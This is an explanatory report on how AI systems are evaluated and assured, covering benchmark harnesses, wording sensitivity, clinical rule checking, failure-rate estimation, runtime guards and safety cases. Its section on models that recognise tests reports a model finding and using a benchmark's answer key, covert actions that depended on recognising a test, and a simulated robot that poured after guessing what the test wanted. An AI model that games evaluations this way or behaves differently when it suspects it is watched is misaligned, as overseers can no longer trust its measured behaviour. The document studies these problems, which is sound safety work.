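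OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with settings that kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but its argument that these settings match its own products is relevant to users of those products. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests models from different companies under the same conditions. Neither score is wrong, but a claim that cites one without naming the harness is incomplete.

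Harness changes also make scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research institute runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. A rise in its scores between January and March could therefore come from the upgrade.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may respond differently if its input looks like a test, whereas a car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of some questions that they belonged to a web research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

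In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. In tests of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and rarer when they introduced it. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on recognising the test, and may not carry over to ordinary use.

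Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use. If a model deceives in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, it deceives in 25% of ordinary cases. The model would then appear to meet a 10% limit, though its rate in ordinary use is two and a half times that.

More tests of the same kind do not reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. If one model behaves safely in every test-like setting and never in ordinary use, and another behaves safely half the time in both, each averages 50% over equal numbers of the two settings. A benchmark made up only of test-like settings is more misleading, because it gives the first model 100%.

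Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Using a method for interpreting a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of the time in a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Something in the model therefore distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but testers would have to measure its behaviour in both settings to learn whether it acts differently as a result.

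Newer results are mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), where language models control simulated robots, the visible reasoning on hazardous tasks suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of closed-loop runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases with such suspicion and 39% of those without. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may prompt both suspicion and refusal. In one run, the model reasoned that a simulated test might call for refusal, but then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim should specify which form of test recognition researchers measured.

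### Small changes of wording

A score can also depend on how the tester phrases the tasks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests "at rates of 5–20 percent" after minor changes in syntax. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which measured something slightly different.

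One study took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence. Eleven models answered all the versions, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wording. The largest difference was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B. All eleven were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so they were not the leading models of 2025.

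The range of a score across wordings can understate how often individual answers change. If ten requests get a refusal only with the first wording and ten others only with the second, the two scores are identical although 20 answers changed. But the range also exaggerates the typical difference between two wordings, because it compares the highest and lowest of 20 scores. In the median case, only 24% of the compared pairs of wordings differed significantly.

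Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are a poor guide to real-world performance and that regulators should not rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several key provisions. The experiment showed that one score for one wording can mislead, though it did not measure real-world performance. Stanovsky and colleagues say a crash test deserves more trust because engineers understand how speed affects the result, so they know that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how punctuation affects a refusal.

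### What benchmarks do well

Most of these faults affect predictions based on a score more than comparisons between models. If 80 tasks are impossible for every model, all the scores are too low, but the ranking may still be right. Leaked answers are worse for comparisons, because one model may have been exposed to more of them than another. Once someone has built the tasks and the automatic marking, testing a new model also takes little work compared with deploying it in hundreds of companies and watching the results.

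Benchmarks can also measure change, as long as the tasks and the harness stay the same. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is far too large to be sampling error. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified also gave a strong signal of progress at first, before scores approached the limit set by its faulty tasks.

Benchmarks can cover abilities that nobody can formally specify. No formula defines a good programmer, so a verifier has nothing to prove, but a test can check whether a particular bug fix works. A single success also shows that a model can do a task, provided the answer had not leaked and the marking was correct. This is useful when testing for dangerous abilities. A failure is weaker evidence, since the model might have succeeded with a better harness.

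### Turning a score into a claim about use

A falsifiable claim about a model's performance in use needs a named population of cases, a prediction made before deployment and a follow-up measurement. A software company might state in December that its maintainers will accept at least 70% of a model's repairs to problems reported from January to March. It would then draw 400 of those repairs at random and reject the claim if the maintainers accept fewer than 265. A model with a true acceptance rate of at least 70% would fall below 265 less than 5% of the time.

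The benchmark score can help the company choose the 70%. If the company records such predictions for several models, it also learns how well the benchmark predicts the company's own results.

Levy and Perl propose a similar approach for regulation. An authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, the developer tests the system against both, and anyone can repeat the test to confirm or overturn the certificate. They outline an example, a car's braking system, but give no measured results. The range of inputs also has to match real conditions, or the certificate will have the same weakness as a benchmark.

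Epic, a maker of hospital software, used records from three health systems to develop a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

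In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold can trade missed cases against false alarms, but it doesn't affect the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Retraining the model can change that order, and so the AUC. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

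Another Michigan study in 2024 examined when the original model raised its scores. It found an AUC of 0.62 when counting only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered.

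## What happens when proof and sampling are applied to the same system?

Epic trained its sepsis model, so Wong and colleagues could only test it on patient records. Clinical software also contains written rules, for example about drugs it must never recommend together, and people can check these rules with both a solver and random tests. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares the two methods on 832 sets of clinical rules.

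### Four checkers and 832 sets of rules

Each item in the collection, CIV-Bench, pairs a set of rules with one safety property. The rules violate the property in 612 items and satisfy it in 220. Some items concern a single visit. In one type, marking a critical measurement as unknown must not make the patient's case less urgent. Others cover a series of visits, where a social need that a doctor has recorded must stay open until someone resolves it. A "stress tier" consists of artificial items. Some contain one faulty rule among many irrelevant ones, and others test whether any combination of whole-number measurements leads to a forbidden recommendation.

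The researchers gave every item to four automated checkers. A solver searched for violations as in the loan example, using bounded model checking and induction for the series of visits. A random tester drew 1,000 inputs or event sequences per item and classified the rules as safe if none violated the property. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, read the rules and gave a verdict, with an example for each violation they reported.

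| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Faulty sets declared safe | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 seconds |

All 17 of Qwen's wrong verdicts were in the stress tier. It missed ten violations but declared only six of those sets safe. The preprint lists no abstentions for Qwen, so the other four misses are unexplained.

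Three physicians also examined 30 of the items, 20 of them faulty, without knowing the answers. By majority vote they found 16 of the 20 faults and raised one false alarm. On the same items, random testing found 18 faults, and the solver and GPT-5.5 found all 20. The physicians often disagreed with each other, and their agreement score was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why 1,000 random tests can miss a fault

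A random test reveals a fault only if it meets all the conditions that trigger the fault. Suppose there are six independent conditions and a random input meets each with probability 1/4. It meets all six with probability (1/4)^6, or 1 in 4,096, so the chance that 1,000 tests find the fault is

1 − (4,095/4,096)^1,000 = 22%

The chance of finding the fault is 98% with four such conditions and 0.006% with twelve. To have a 95% chance of finding it, a tester would need about 12,300 tests for six conditions and 50 million for twelve. A solver can work backwards from the conditions in the rules, so it does not depend on drawing the right input by chance.

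In CIV-Bench, random testing found every fault up to a depth of four, then 56.5% at depth six, 100% at depth eight, 50% at depth ten and 35.7% at depth twelve. Depth is the number of coinciding conditions for a single visit and the number of visits for a course of care. In the stress tier, it is the difficulty of the computation. The preprint attributes the higher rate at depth eight to a different mix of items. Depth alone does not determine how rare a fault is. If a random input meets each of eight independent conditions with probability 1/2, it meets all eight once in 256 draws on average, so 1,000 tests will almost certainly find the fault.

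The percentages correspond to 27 missed faults at depth six, 7 at depth ten and 9 at depth twelve. Random testing also missed 27 faults in courses of care and 16 in the stress tier, so the misses at depth six were probably all faults that need a particular sequence of visits. In one such fault, the rules close a patient's recorded social need after several visits although nobody has addressed it. Random events almost never occur in the order that triggers it.

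The physicians found every fault up to depth three, but missed one of four at depth four and three of four at depth six. This fits the same pattern, but four items per depth are too few to measure a trend.

### Three published guidelines

The researchers also translated three medical guidelines into rules. For each guideline, the solver proved that the faithful translation satisfied a safety property. When the researchers then introduced a plausible mistake, the solver produced an example of a patient whom the faulty rules would harm.

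| Guideline | Property | Mistake introduced | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever in infants aged 8 to 60 days | Do not discharge an infant with a high-risk blood marker | The rules ignore one marker, the neutrophil count | A 22-day-old with a high neutrophil count goes home |
| Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy | Treat if the upper value is at least 160 or the lower at least 110 | "And" replaces "or" | A patient with only one high value goes untreated |
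| Stroke | Do not give the clot-dissolving drug alteplase at blood pressures of 185/110 or above, or after bleeding in the skull | The rules omit the limit on the lower value | A patient whose lower value is too high receives the drug |

The infant example has 53 ages and five yes-or-no findings, or 53 × 2^5 = 1,696 cases. If the rules are otherwise correct, the missing marker affects the 39 ages from 22 to 60 days when every other finding is normal, or 2.3% of all cases. A thousand random tests would almost certainly find this error too. The exercise shows that a solver can catch realistic mistakes in translating a guideline, but it doesn't show that random testing would miss them.

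### How much the perfect score proves

The researchers identified the faulty items by running every possible input through the rules or exploring every state that a series of visits could reach. An exhaustive test would therefore also have been a proof for each of the 832 items. The results show the weakness of 1,000 random draws rather than of testing in general. A solver has an advantage over exhaustive testing when there are too many cases to run, as in the loan table with twenty extra questions, but CIV-Bench has no items of that size.

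The rule sets are synthetic, and the authors have not tested the method on a live system. One of the authors, a physician, wrote the properties. Real rules about drugs and urgency often have exceptions, which a specification has to include. The authors work for Waymark, a company that provides free medical and social services to Medicaid patients in the United States.

GPT-5.5's perfect score contradicted the researchers' expectation that the solver would find more violations than every other method. For a faulty set of rules, its answer is as reliable as the solver's, because every example it gave showed a real violation when the researchers ran it. For the 220 sets without a fault, the solver's verdict is stronger because it rests on a deduction that covers every input, while the language model's is a judgment with a good record. If the 612 faults were a random sample of similar ones, that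 record would support a miss rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The rate could differ for harder rules, as it did for Qwen.

The reported verdicts also depend on the software that runs the solver. During the study, the researchers' program briefly reported rules as safe when the solver had run out of time. The researchers noticed the error because they already knew the right answers, and they changed the program to report an abstention instead. A hospital checking its own rules would not have known answers to compare with the results.

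### Exact counts and estimated rates for neural networks

Researchers have made a similar comparison for trained networks, this time of two ways to measure how often a network fails. An algorithm called Exact Count divides a region of inputs into smaller and smaller parts until the property holds everywhere or nowhere in each part. It then adds up the failing parts to get the exact failure rate over the region. *RoMA* (2021) introduced a method that estimates this rate by sampling, without access to the weights:

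1. Make many small random changes to one input.
2. For each changed input, record the highest confidence that the network assigns to a wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and test again.
4. Calculate from the curve how often the score would cross the threshold for a failure.

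Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the network fails if a score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so a normal distribution gives a failure rate of about 1 in 3.5 million. RoMA could estimate this rate from 1,000 samples, whereas a tester who only counts failures would need about 10 million tests without a failure.

The saving comes from assuming the curve keeps its shape far beyond the recorded scores. Suppose one change in 10,000 hits a narrow fault where the wrong answer's score jumps to 0.90. A sample of 1,000 changes misses this fault 90% of the time, and the recorded scores may then fit the curve perfectly. The true failure rate would be about 350 times the estimate. Levy and Perl, who want regulators to use RoMA, acknowledge that it could certify an unsafe system in this way.

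An extension called gRoMA repeats the procedure for randomly chosen inputs from one category, such as pictures of pedestrians, and averages the results. It limits the error with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by at least t is at most

2 × e^(−2nt²)

Estimating an average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs. Levy and Perl give an example with a limit of one failure in a billion and 99% confidence. Estimating the average to within one in a billion at that confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion inputs, even when only errors in one direction count. The inequality also covers only the random choice of inputs, not errors in the individual RoMA scores.

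Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, ran both methods on twelve networks. Exact Count finished within the 24-hour limit on six, all of them small artificial networks.

| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count's time | RoMA's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
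| 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | unknown | 0.8% to 2.8% | over 24 hours each | 10 to 15 minutes each |

The results of RoMA and Exact Count never differed by more than one percentage point, and RoMA's running time hardly depended on the network. But Exact Count was faster on two of the six networks. Levy and Perl present the close agreement as a result for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. The original experiment does not support this, because Exact Count did not finish on any of those five networks.

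An error of one percentage point is also large when failures are rare. For a network that fails on 0.1% of inputs, it would be ten times the failure rate. The six networks fail on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs, so the comparison provides no evidence about the low failure rates that matter for safety.

The agreement also concerns only how often failures occur, not whether any exist. Katz and colleagues had already shown that 35 of 36 collision avoidance networks violate the property tested here, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. RoMA estimates that violations make up roughly 1% to 3% of the region. Even an estimate of one in a trillion would not prove that there were none. A verifier can stop at one counterexample, but Exact Count has to account for the whole region, so it struggles on networks that verifiers handle easily.

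RoMA's assumption that scores follow a bell curve often fails for text. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of the 1,821 sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the test for a bell curve even after the transformation.

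There were few enough possible typing errors to test them all. From 500 sentences, RoMA estimated that one model was correct 94.44% of the time and the other 93.94%. Testing every error gave 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were close, but with failures on about 6% of inputs, simply counting the failures in the sample would also have worked well. The shape of the curve matters most for failures too rare to appear in the sample, and this test included no such failures.

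### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

RoMA extrapolates from samples because counting failures gives little information about rare ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample without any failures cannot distinguish a failure probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to prevent catastrophic behaviour by AI systems, hopes to get past this limit by analysing a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output, or the probability of a given output, more accurately than random sampling. In its introductory example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the combined probability is 10^−18. Measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million samples,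 while sampling until a catastrophe occurs takes about 10^18.

This estimate depends on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The joint failures of Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions show how easily such a claim can be wrong. For a network, someone would have to use the weights to show that the conditions are independent.

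The center conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm at least match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. The explanation may be incomprehensible to people. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalise from samples, but the center has no formal definition of this kind of deduction. It hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

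The center began with simpler problems, such as calculating how often a random direction lies on the correct side of several random planes at once. With two perpendicular lines in two dimensions, the answer is exactly one quarter, which can be calculated without sampling any directions. The center then moved on to networks with random weights, and reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

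Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, solve the problem for wide networks with random weights. A single ReLU unit shows the principle. Suppose it receives z = 3·x1 + 4·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then z has mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the unit's average output is

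5/√(2π) = 1.99

The same description gives the probability of a rare event. z exceeds 25 only when it is more than five standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs.

After a ReLU, the values are no longer normally distributed. The algorithm therefore also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe the mean and spread of the values, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a normal distribution. It calculates them layer by layer without running any input through the network. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in sufficiently wide networks but takes more computation.

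Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on rare outputs by estimating how often a value in the final hidden layer exceeded a threshold, using networks with 256 units per layer. They limited computation to about what 5,695 random samples would need. For probabilities near 1 in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value. With the same computation, random sampling would have a typical error of about ten times the true value, making it less accurate than always guessing zero. The algorithm remained more accurate than the other methods down to probabilities of around 1 in 57 million.

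These results are for random networks, which do nothing useful. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation does not account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that an algorithm for trained networks will need a record of the training. The advantage over sampling also shrinks with depth. With two hidden layers, the best versions estimated average outputs about 1,000 times as accurately as sampling, measured by squared error. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The guarantees concern the average error over many random networks, so a single estimate has no confidence interval. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

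For trained language models, the best evidence comes from transformers with one, two or four layers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate how often such a model chooses a particular next token when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest events are imprecise.

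Methods that search for inputs leading to the rare token often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method records the model's internal values for n inputs and splits each record into a part that favours the token and a remainder. Combining every part with every remainder gives n² artificial records. This method never returned zero but usually overestimated the probability, probably because the parts and remainders are not independent.

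Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in steps. If one record in ten reaches the first level and a tenth of those at each level reach the next, the sixth level has a probability of one in a million. At each level, the program discards the records that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but the errors varied more from token to token.

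Which method is better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When the two were penalized about equally, the stepwise method performed better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods performed about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method performed better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency may suit a check against a safety limit, but the estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound, so a system could still exceed the limit.

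### What each method returns

An abstention here means that a method ends without a verdict.

| Method | Proof | Counterexample | Failure rate | Score | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver or complete network verifier | yes | yes | no | no | if time runs out |
| Interval or linear bounds | yes | no | no | no | if the bounds are too loose |
| Running every case | yes, if all pass | yes | exact, if the frequency of each case is known | no | if time runs out |
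| Exact Count | yes, if the count is zero | yes | exact over the region | no | if time runs out |
| Random tests drawn from operation | no | if a test fails | with a confidence level | no | no |
| Guided search for failures | no | if it finds one | no | no | if it finds none |
| RoMA | no | if a sample fails | estimate that assumes a bell curve | no | if the scores do not fit the curve |
| Estimation from weights | no | no | estimate without a confidence level | no | no |
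| Language model as judge | no | yes, but someone has to check it | no | no | if its instructions allow it |
| Benchmark | no | each failed task, if the marking is right | only for the population that the tasks represent | yes | no |

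## How are proofs, tests and runtime checks combined to approve a system?

Proofs, tests or runtime checks alone are not enough to approve a car that brakes using a neural network. Engineers therefore often split a system into parts and check each part with the method that suits it. A common design pairs a trained model, which nobody can fully verify, with a verified guard that either accepts the model's decision or replaces it.

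### What a guard can promise

The single unit that brakes when z = 2v − d + 5 is above zero can serve as a guard for the full braking network. The network receives the camera image, while the guard receives the speed v and a distance d measured by radar. The car brakes if either one outputs "brake".

The earlier proof about this unit shows that the car brakes for any obstacle within 2v metres, provided the radar is accurate. The network's output can't cancel this braking, so the proof doesn't involve the network's weights and still holds after engineers retrain it.

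The constant 5 allows for errors in the radar. If the radar overstates distances by less than 5 metres, an obstacle at a true distance of at most 2v has a measured distance below 2v + 5, so z is above zero and the car still brakes. If it overstates them by 5 metres or more, the guard may fail to act.

The proof shows that the car respects one limit, but not that its decisions are good. It would still hold for a network that brakes hard on an empty motorway, because this guard can add braking but never remove it. Engineers could let the guard block braking whenever the radar detects nothing, but it would then sometimes stop the network from braking for a pedestrian the radar had missed. A guard also needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks. A car can stop and a lender's program can refer an applicant to a loan officer, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

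In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend guards because they consider it infeasible to understand a trained model well enough to rule out faults. In one of their examples, a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. Designers can also change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own isolated track does not need a network that recognises pedestrians.

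### Guards that rely on learned perception

On a public road, a guard needs data about what is around the car. That data usually comes from a trained network, so the network's errors affect the guard too. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard receives the distance to whatever is behind her and does not intervene, so the car hits her even though the proof about the guard is still correct.

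In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times. It classified her as a bicycle only 2.6 seconds before the impact, then changed its classification twice more. Because of these changes, the tracking program never determined where she was heading, so a runtime guard that depended on it would have had no path to check.

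Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, five of which show the main trade-offs:

| Design | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, no guard | No assurance |
| Guard that uses the car's learned perception | Engineers can verify the guard's logic but not its inputs |
| The same guard, with two different perception networks contributing to its inputs | Weak assurance |
| Simple backup with conventional sensors and software | Strong assurance, but its interventions may be crude |
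| Simple backup together with the weakly assured guard | Strong assurance, and the backup has to act less often |

A typical simple backup is emergency braking triggered by a forward-looking radar, but it covers only some of the dangers. In one study, it took 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents with human drivers, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A backup that often brakes hard would also be unpopular.

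Nuclear power stations put a limitation system between the control system that runs the plant and the shutdown system that stops it. The limitation system keeps the plant within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and the shutdown system steps in if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target, and the other two make shutdowns rare. Similarly, a car's main network might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the simple backup would treat it as an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate program that treats every unidentified object as an obstacle could have changed lanes before that.

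Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of such layers, because the layers may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely on the extra networks only to reduce how often the backup has to act.

### Safety cases and their defeaters

Approval still requires an explanation of why a proof about the guard, a test of the radar and a monitor's log are together sufficient. In many industries this explanation is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

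*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is divided into sub-claims until each one can be supported directly with evidence. Formal methods are one of seven families of evidence, which also include expert judgement and data from operation.

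The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may overlook its weaknesses. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. For example, "The car failed to brake in test 212" contradicts a claim, while "All the tests took place in dry weather" only weakens the evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, meaning that after critical examination no doubt remains that could overturn the top claim.

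Defeaters make a safety case falsifiable if its writers specify in advance what evidence would confirm each one. "The radar may be unreliable" is too vague to test. "The radar overstates the distance by 5 metres or more in over 1 in 2,000 encounters" can be measured, and it is clear which sub-claim would fail if it were confirmed. The top claim would then lose its support, although it might still be true.

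### A safety case for automatic braking

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for the braking car with its radar guard. The ODD limits the speed to 24 metres per second (86 km/h) and requires enough grip to slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The top claim is that the car fails to stop in time in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stationary obstacle in which its monitor reports normal conditions.

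| Sub-claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard brakes whenever the measured distance is below 2v + 5 | Proof, plus tests on the car's own computer | One test in which the installed program does not brake |
| Within the ODD, a car that starts braking 2v metres from an obstacle stops in time | Calculation and brake tests | A measured stopping distance above 2v |
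| The radar misses the obstacle or overstates its distance by 5 metres or more in at most 1 in 2,000 encounters | Random sample of encounters | A higher rate in later driving |
| The car is outside its ODD in at most 1 in 2,000 encounters in which the monitor reports normal conditions | Monitor logs compared with independent measurements from a random sample | A higher rate of unreported ice or excess speed |

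If the first two sub-claims hold, the car can fail to stop only after a radar error or an unreported departure from the ODD. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most

1/2,000 + 1/2,000 = 1/1,000

This sum is valid even if the two kinds of failure are not independent. For 95% confidence in the total, the engineers need 97.5% confidence in each rate. That takes ln(0.025)/ln(1 − 0.0005), or 7,376, random encounters without a failure of either kind.

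Now suppose a reviewer points out that the brakes take half a second to respond. The car travels v/2 metres in that time, so it stops within 2v metres only if

v/2 + v²/(2a) ≤ 2v

which simplifies to v ≤ 3a. With a = 6, the highest safe speed is 18 metres per second (65 km/h) instead of 24. The second sub-claim is therefore false at higher speeds, although the proof about the guard was correct. The manufacturer can lower the speed limit in the ODD. Alternatively, it can make the guard brake at a distance of 2.5 seconds, which is enough at 24 metres per second, and prove the new property.

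The case does not cover a child who runs into the road ten metres ahead, or how often the car brakes for no reason. Each needs its own claim. Sampling is the natural source of evidence on unnecessary braking, because testers can count it during ordinary driving.

Engineers can also look for early signs that a safety case is failing. A safety performance indicator measures whether a lesser claim holds, such as that the car keeps one metre away from pedestrians. A car may come closer than that without injuring anyone. But if one car does so often, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the safety case itself may be wrong. In the braking case, radar errors of more than 3 metres could serve as an indicator. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

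A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The evidence may then apply to a model that is no longer in use.

### How analysis reduces the need for testing

Analysis can make a short test much more informative. By the formula from Littlewood and Strigini, a program about which nothing else is known, and which has run for n hours without failing, has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of running for another 10n hours. Suppose instead that proofs and reviews have made engineers 95% confident that the program has no faults. Let s be the probability that a faulty version would survive the first n hours. If a faulty version fails at a constant rate, the chance that the program runs for another 10n hours is then

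(0.95 + 0.05 × s^11) / (0.95 + 0.05 × s)

Whatever s is, this never falls below 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, to argue that n hours of testing can support a prediction about another 10n hours. As in Littlewood and Strigini's model, nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so the engineers must be able to justify the 95%.

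In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new type of aircraft flies 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin service. The first year's record then supports continued service in the second year, when more aircraft are flying. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept because the risk is tolerable from the start. The approach suits a guard much better than a trained network, because nobody can currently justify 95% confidence that a large network has no faults.

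### What official rules accept

Aviation authorities recognise DO-178C, a guidance document under which developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and verify every step. Under its supplement DO-333, proofs can replace some reviews and tests if the developer can show that the method is sound. Proofs are optional, and developers still have to test the program on the computer that will run it.

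Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, but whether this is true depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the flight control program MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Bloomfield and Rushby class MCAS as a system failure, in which components can each meet their requirements and still cause an accident together. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes, because the requirements themselves were unsafe.

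Unlike a network's weights, a conventional guard's code can be traced to requirements in the way DO-178C calls for. Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses using such guards for less trusted components.

For learned components, European aviation guidance allows formal methods without requiring them. EASA's joint project with Collins Aerospace on the network that estimates remaining useful life produced the 2023 research report ForMuLA, which is not binding. It examined how proofs could help satisfy EASA's objectives for trained models. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed guidance for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked for several years on ARP6983, a joint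 process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. Process standards of this kind generally set objectives and let the developer propose the evidence, which can include proofs.

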